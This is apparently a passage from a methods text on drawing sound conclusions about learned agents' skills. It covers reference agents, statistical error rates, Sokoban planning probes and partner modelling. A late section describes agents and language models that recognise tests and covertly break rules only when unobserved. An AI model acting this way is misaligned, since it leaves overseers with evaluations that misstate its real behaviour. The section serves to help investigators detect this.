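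Investigators can also write reference agents by hand, as Barton and colleagues did with their Chaser and Spring predators. These agents have known skills, but they may be much easier to tell apart than learned ones. The springs acted on the Spring predators all the time, and the Chasers never responded to one another. Members of a learned team may respond to one another only in rare situations, and a learned team that doesn't coordinate may still have shared habits that look like coordination.

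Suppose a measure of dependence has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Among the hand-written agents, Chasers average 0 and Springs average 4, so an investigator who flags every team above 2 as coordinating will misjudge about 2% of each kind. Suppose also that learned teams average 3 if they coordinate and 1 if they don't. With the same threshold, she will miss 16% of the coordinating teams and wrongly flag 16% of the others. If one learned team in five coordinates, 57% of the teams she flags will be coordinating, whereas the error rates for the hand-written agents would have led her to expect 91%.

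Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. A test that separates very ill patients from healthy volunteers often does worse in an ordinary clinic, where many patients have a mild form of the disease or something that resembles it.

The investigator can make her reference agents harder to tell apart. For example, she can switch the springs on in only 5%, 10% or 20% of time steps to find the weakest response her test detects. For the teams without the skill, she can train agents that can see the prey but not one another. They will pick up many habits of ordinary learned teams but can't respond directly to a teammate. She should choose the threshold using some of these agents and measure the error rates on others, since a threshold usually performs better on the agents used to choose it.

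A small set of reference agents leaves the test's error rates uncertain. If the test detects 18 of 20 skilled agents, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. If it flags none of 20 unskilled agents, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires about 60 unskilled agents with no false alarms.

### Episodes and training runs

Ten thousand episodes from one trained team can show very precisely what that team does. They are much weaker evidence about the training method, because another run with a different random seed might produce a team that behaves differently. If there are k training runs with n episodes each, the standard error of the method's average result is

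√( σ²_run / k + σ²_episode / (kn) )

Here σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs, and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes of one team. Suppose σ_run is 10 percentage points and a typical team succeeds in half its episodes, so σ_episode is 50 points. With one run of 10,000 episodes, the standard error is 0.5 points for that team's success rate but 10 points for the method's. Ten runs of 100 episodes each reduce the method's standard error to 3.5 points, with a tenth as many episodes in total. An investigator with only one run also cannot estimate how much runs vary.

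To compare two training methods, a researcher can pair runs that share a seed and count how often one method does better. If the methods were equally good, a given method would win all of four pairs with probability 1/16 (about 6%) and all of five pairs with probability 1/32 (about 3%). She therefore needs at least five pairs to reach the usual 5% threshold in a one-sided test.

Cross-play can also make a sample look bigger than it is. Ten training runs give 90 pairings of agents from different runs, if it matters which agent takes which role. But one badly trained agent takes part in 18 of them, so the 90 scores aren't independent.

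### Many comparisons, and predictions made in advance

Suppose the investigator measures dependence in four ways at five time lags, and the robots actually ignore each other. If the 20 tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests would need a p-value of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 or lower. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect.

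If the investigator only wants to know how common a property is, she can instead compare the number of positive results with the number expected by chance. In the audit by Tessera and colleagues, for example, memory significantly raised returns in 16 of the 37 scenarios. If memory had never helped, about two scenarios would have shown a significant gain by chance (37 × 0.05 ≈ 1.9). So memory clearly helped in many scenarios, but one or two of the 16 may be false positives.

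These corrections work only if she counts every comparison she tried, including those she abandoned. Before she looks at the trained agents, she should therefore write down the claim, the measure, the lag, the threshold, the number of runs and any reason for excluding an episode. If she later notices something unexpected, she can report it as a new hypothesis and test it on new training runs.

### Planning in Sokoban

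Researchers can sometimes check a conclusion drawn from behaviour by looking inside the network. One example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure. They judged planning entirely by behaviour. In their view, an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar puzzles, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute.

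Their best-known network has a memory and repeats its calculations three times before each move. It solved 99% of new puzzles from the easier set. Although it had trained with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven. To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers made networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle. This raised success on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5% across five networks tested on the same 5,000 puzzles. A simpler network with memory gained nothing from waiting, so the extra steps alone didn't make the puzzles easier.

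Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle, returning to its starting point without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty puzzles, most of which started within the first five steps. The researchers suspected that the network was gaining time to plan, though an observer might have thought it was confused.

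If the network paces to gain time, it should pace less when given extra time. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also stopped the network just as it was about to start a cycle and made it wait for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of puzzles, it then followed the same route as before for at least 30 steps. They also trained new networks that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these networks waited instead of pacing, while the total time they spent waiting and pacing stayed about the same.

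Evidence from inside the network makes it less likely that pacing is just a habit at the start of every puzzle. Such a habit could also explain the effect of forced waiting, because it might end while the network stood still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts some fact from a network's activations, to predict which way each box would move from each square. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which falls if the probe predicts moves that never happen or misses moves that do. The score was 51% at the start of a pacing cycle, compared with 68% at the same time step in episodes where the network wasn't pacing. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points otherwise. So the network tended to pace when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster while it did so.

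### Changing the plan inside the network

A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to change the plan as well as read it. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and their network normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activations so that a probe would read a plan to take the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions. The table shows how often the network solved the puzzle by the long route, with the result for random changes after the slash.

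| Part of the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 94.6% / 33.7% | 90.1% / 29.8% | 98.8% / 27.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2% / 31.5% | 72.7% / 30.9% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network acts on the plan. However, the random changes used as a control also sent the network the long way in about 30% of cases in most of the tests, which makes the 56.2% for the box's route in layer 1 much less impressive. The 200 puzzles of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

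Bush and colleagues also saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better a probe could read the plan in a saved version, the more additional puzzles that version solved when it had time to think. This is consistent with the plan producing the benefit. But the plan and the benefit from thinking time could both improve with training for separate reasons, so the interventions are stronger evidence.

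The behavioural and internal studies both found that these networks plan, but the internal studies at first differed on how. Bush and colleagues thought the process resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that their network compared the values of complete plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense.

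Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the network's weights directly and found details that the behavioural tests had not revealed. The network extends paths from both boxes and targets, and removes paths that meet obstacles. When two paths compete, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other. Their detailed analysis covers one network, but they found the same main mechanisms in four others.

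### Probes that predict actions without affecting them

Internal evidence can mislead in the same way as recordings of behaviour. A 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues compared how well several probes predicted the future with how often changing the activations they read had the intended effect on the network's actions. The study counted a change as successful if the researchers could produce any one of several alternative actions.

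| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Intended effect, on average | Intended effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicted the player's direction well, but using it to change the network's activations barely affected the player. Bush and colleagues had redirected the player in more than 90% of their puzzles. Their study used a different network, simpler puzzles and another way of changing the activations, so neither result necessarily holds elsewhere.

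The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues explains part of the gap. Some parts of the network vary with the plan without helping to carry it out, and the earlier probes had also relied on these. This is the same problem as with the two robots that follow a light. When the researchers changed only the parts they had identified as storing the player's path, the best-case result rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. The result was still fairly low because those parts affect the player only when it isn't pushing a box.

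They checked their identification by erasing what the network had stored from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 channels they had labelled as holding paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To check that the difference wasn't due only to the number of channels, they also erased it from a random 37 of the 59, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. They could not interpret 21 of the channels.

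### What an agent remembers about its partner

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025). Their agent made soup in Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent had a memory and could tell its partner which job to do, but couldn't see the partner's speeds directly. It received reward only for soup.

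The researchers compared it with three other trained agents. One had no memory, one had trained with a single partner, and one had trained with varied partners but couldn't assign jobs. This is a more demanding comparison than one with hand-written agents because these agents learned to play the same game.

The main agent made more soup with its test partners than the agent without memory or the one trained with a single partner. It also more consistently gave partners the job they were faster at. The test partners weren't entirely new, because two of the five waiting times used to set their speeds had also occurred in training. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths. Production dropped and then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other job. This shows that the agent had learned to deal with a change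 of partner, but not that it could do so without practice, because half of its training episodes had included such changes.

Probes could also read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode they did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent worked with its partner. They were most accurate for the main agent and least accurate for the agent that couldn't assign jobs. Both the behaviour and the probes suggest that the agent learns about its partner.

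However, the probes also did better than chance on the agent that had trained with only one partner and so never had a reason to tell partners apart. Its memory probably contains traces of a partner's speed because a faster partner changes what the agent sees. An investigator who had probed only this agent might have concluded that it had learned to model its partners.

The probes were also not tested on unfamiliar partners. For each of 46 partners, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained the probes on 16 episodes and tested them on 4. The 20 seeds per partner were repeated episodes, not separate training runs. The researchers also did not change the agent's memory to see whether it would assign jobs differently, though they suggest transplanting memory from one episode into another as future work. If the agent uses its memory to assign jobs, giving it the memory of a fast server just as it meets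 a slow one should make it ask the slow partner to serve at first.

### Agents that recognise a test

The checks so far assume that an agent behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. This assumption can fail even if the policy has no concept of a test, because the policy can respond to anything that is always present in tests and never in ordinary use. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests from simple signs such as an unmoved steering wheel, and to reduce their emissions only then.

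Language models can often recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of tests and real conversations or tasks. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the actual test as more likely to be one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that doing so changes their behaviour.

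*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated. A wrong belief about a test can also change behaviour, as in the 2026 incident at OpenAI, where many agents prepared for a check that didn't exist.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary episodes but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The investigator sees it break the rule in only 2% of her tests. Running more tests makes her more certain of the wrong figure. Reference agents won't reveal the error either, unless some of them also behave differently when they recognise a test.

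She can reduce the problem by building tests from real episodes and changing as little as possible. She can also train a classifier to tell her tests from ordinary use, using only what the agent observes. If the classifier succeeds, the agent could in principle tell them apart too, but a failure doesn't rule this out, because the agent may have noticed something the classifier missed.

A more direct check is to keep the task the same and vary only the signs that it is a test. If the agent's behaviour changes, the investigator's results may not apply to ordinary use. If it doesn't, she has ruled out only the signs she varied. If logs of ordinary use exist, she should also compare how often the behaviour occurs there and in her tests.

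### What to report

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge a behavioural inference. The last column gives an invented example for the two robots at the doorway.

| Item | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording, fixed before the test, and the result that would count against it | B stops because it sees A approaching. The claim is wrong if B stops just as often without A. |
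| Access | Whether the investigator had recordings, could rerun the agent or could change a run midway, and whether she saw its internals | She could rerun B with and without A but couldn't examine B's network. |
| Rivals tested | Each simpler explanation, the result that bears on it, and any explanation she left untested | B didn't pause in an empty corridor or when the chime sounded alone. She didn't test whether B responds only to A's colour. |
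| Controls | Comparison agents, control changes, shuffles and the number of comparisons tried | B kept moving when a trolley of A's size stood beside its path. She tried two measures and reports both. |
| Error rates | Misses and false alarms, the number and kind of reference agents, and the assumed share of agents with the skill | The test detected 54 of 60 trained robots that give way and flagged 3 of 60 that don't. If one robot in five gives way, a positive verdict is right about 82% of the time. |
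| Scope | The number of training runs, the situations and partners covered, and whether the agent could have recognised the test | She tested one trained robot at one doorway in 400 runs. The result doesn't cover other robots trained in the same way, and B's camera could see the test equipment. |
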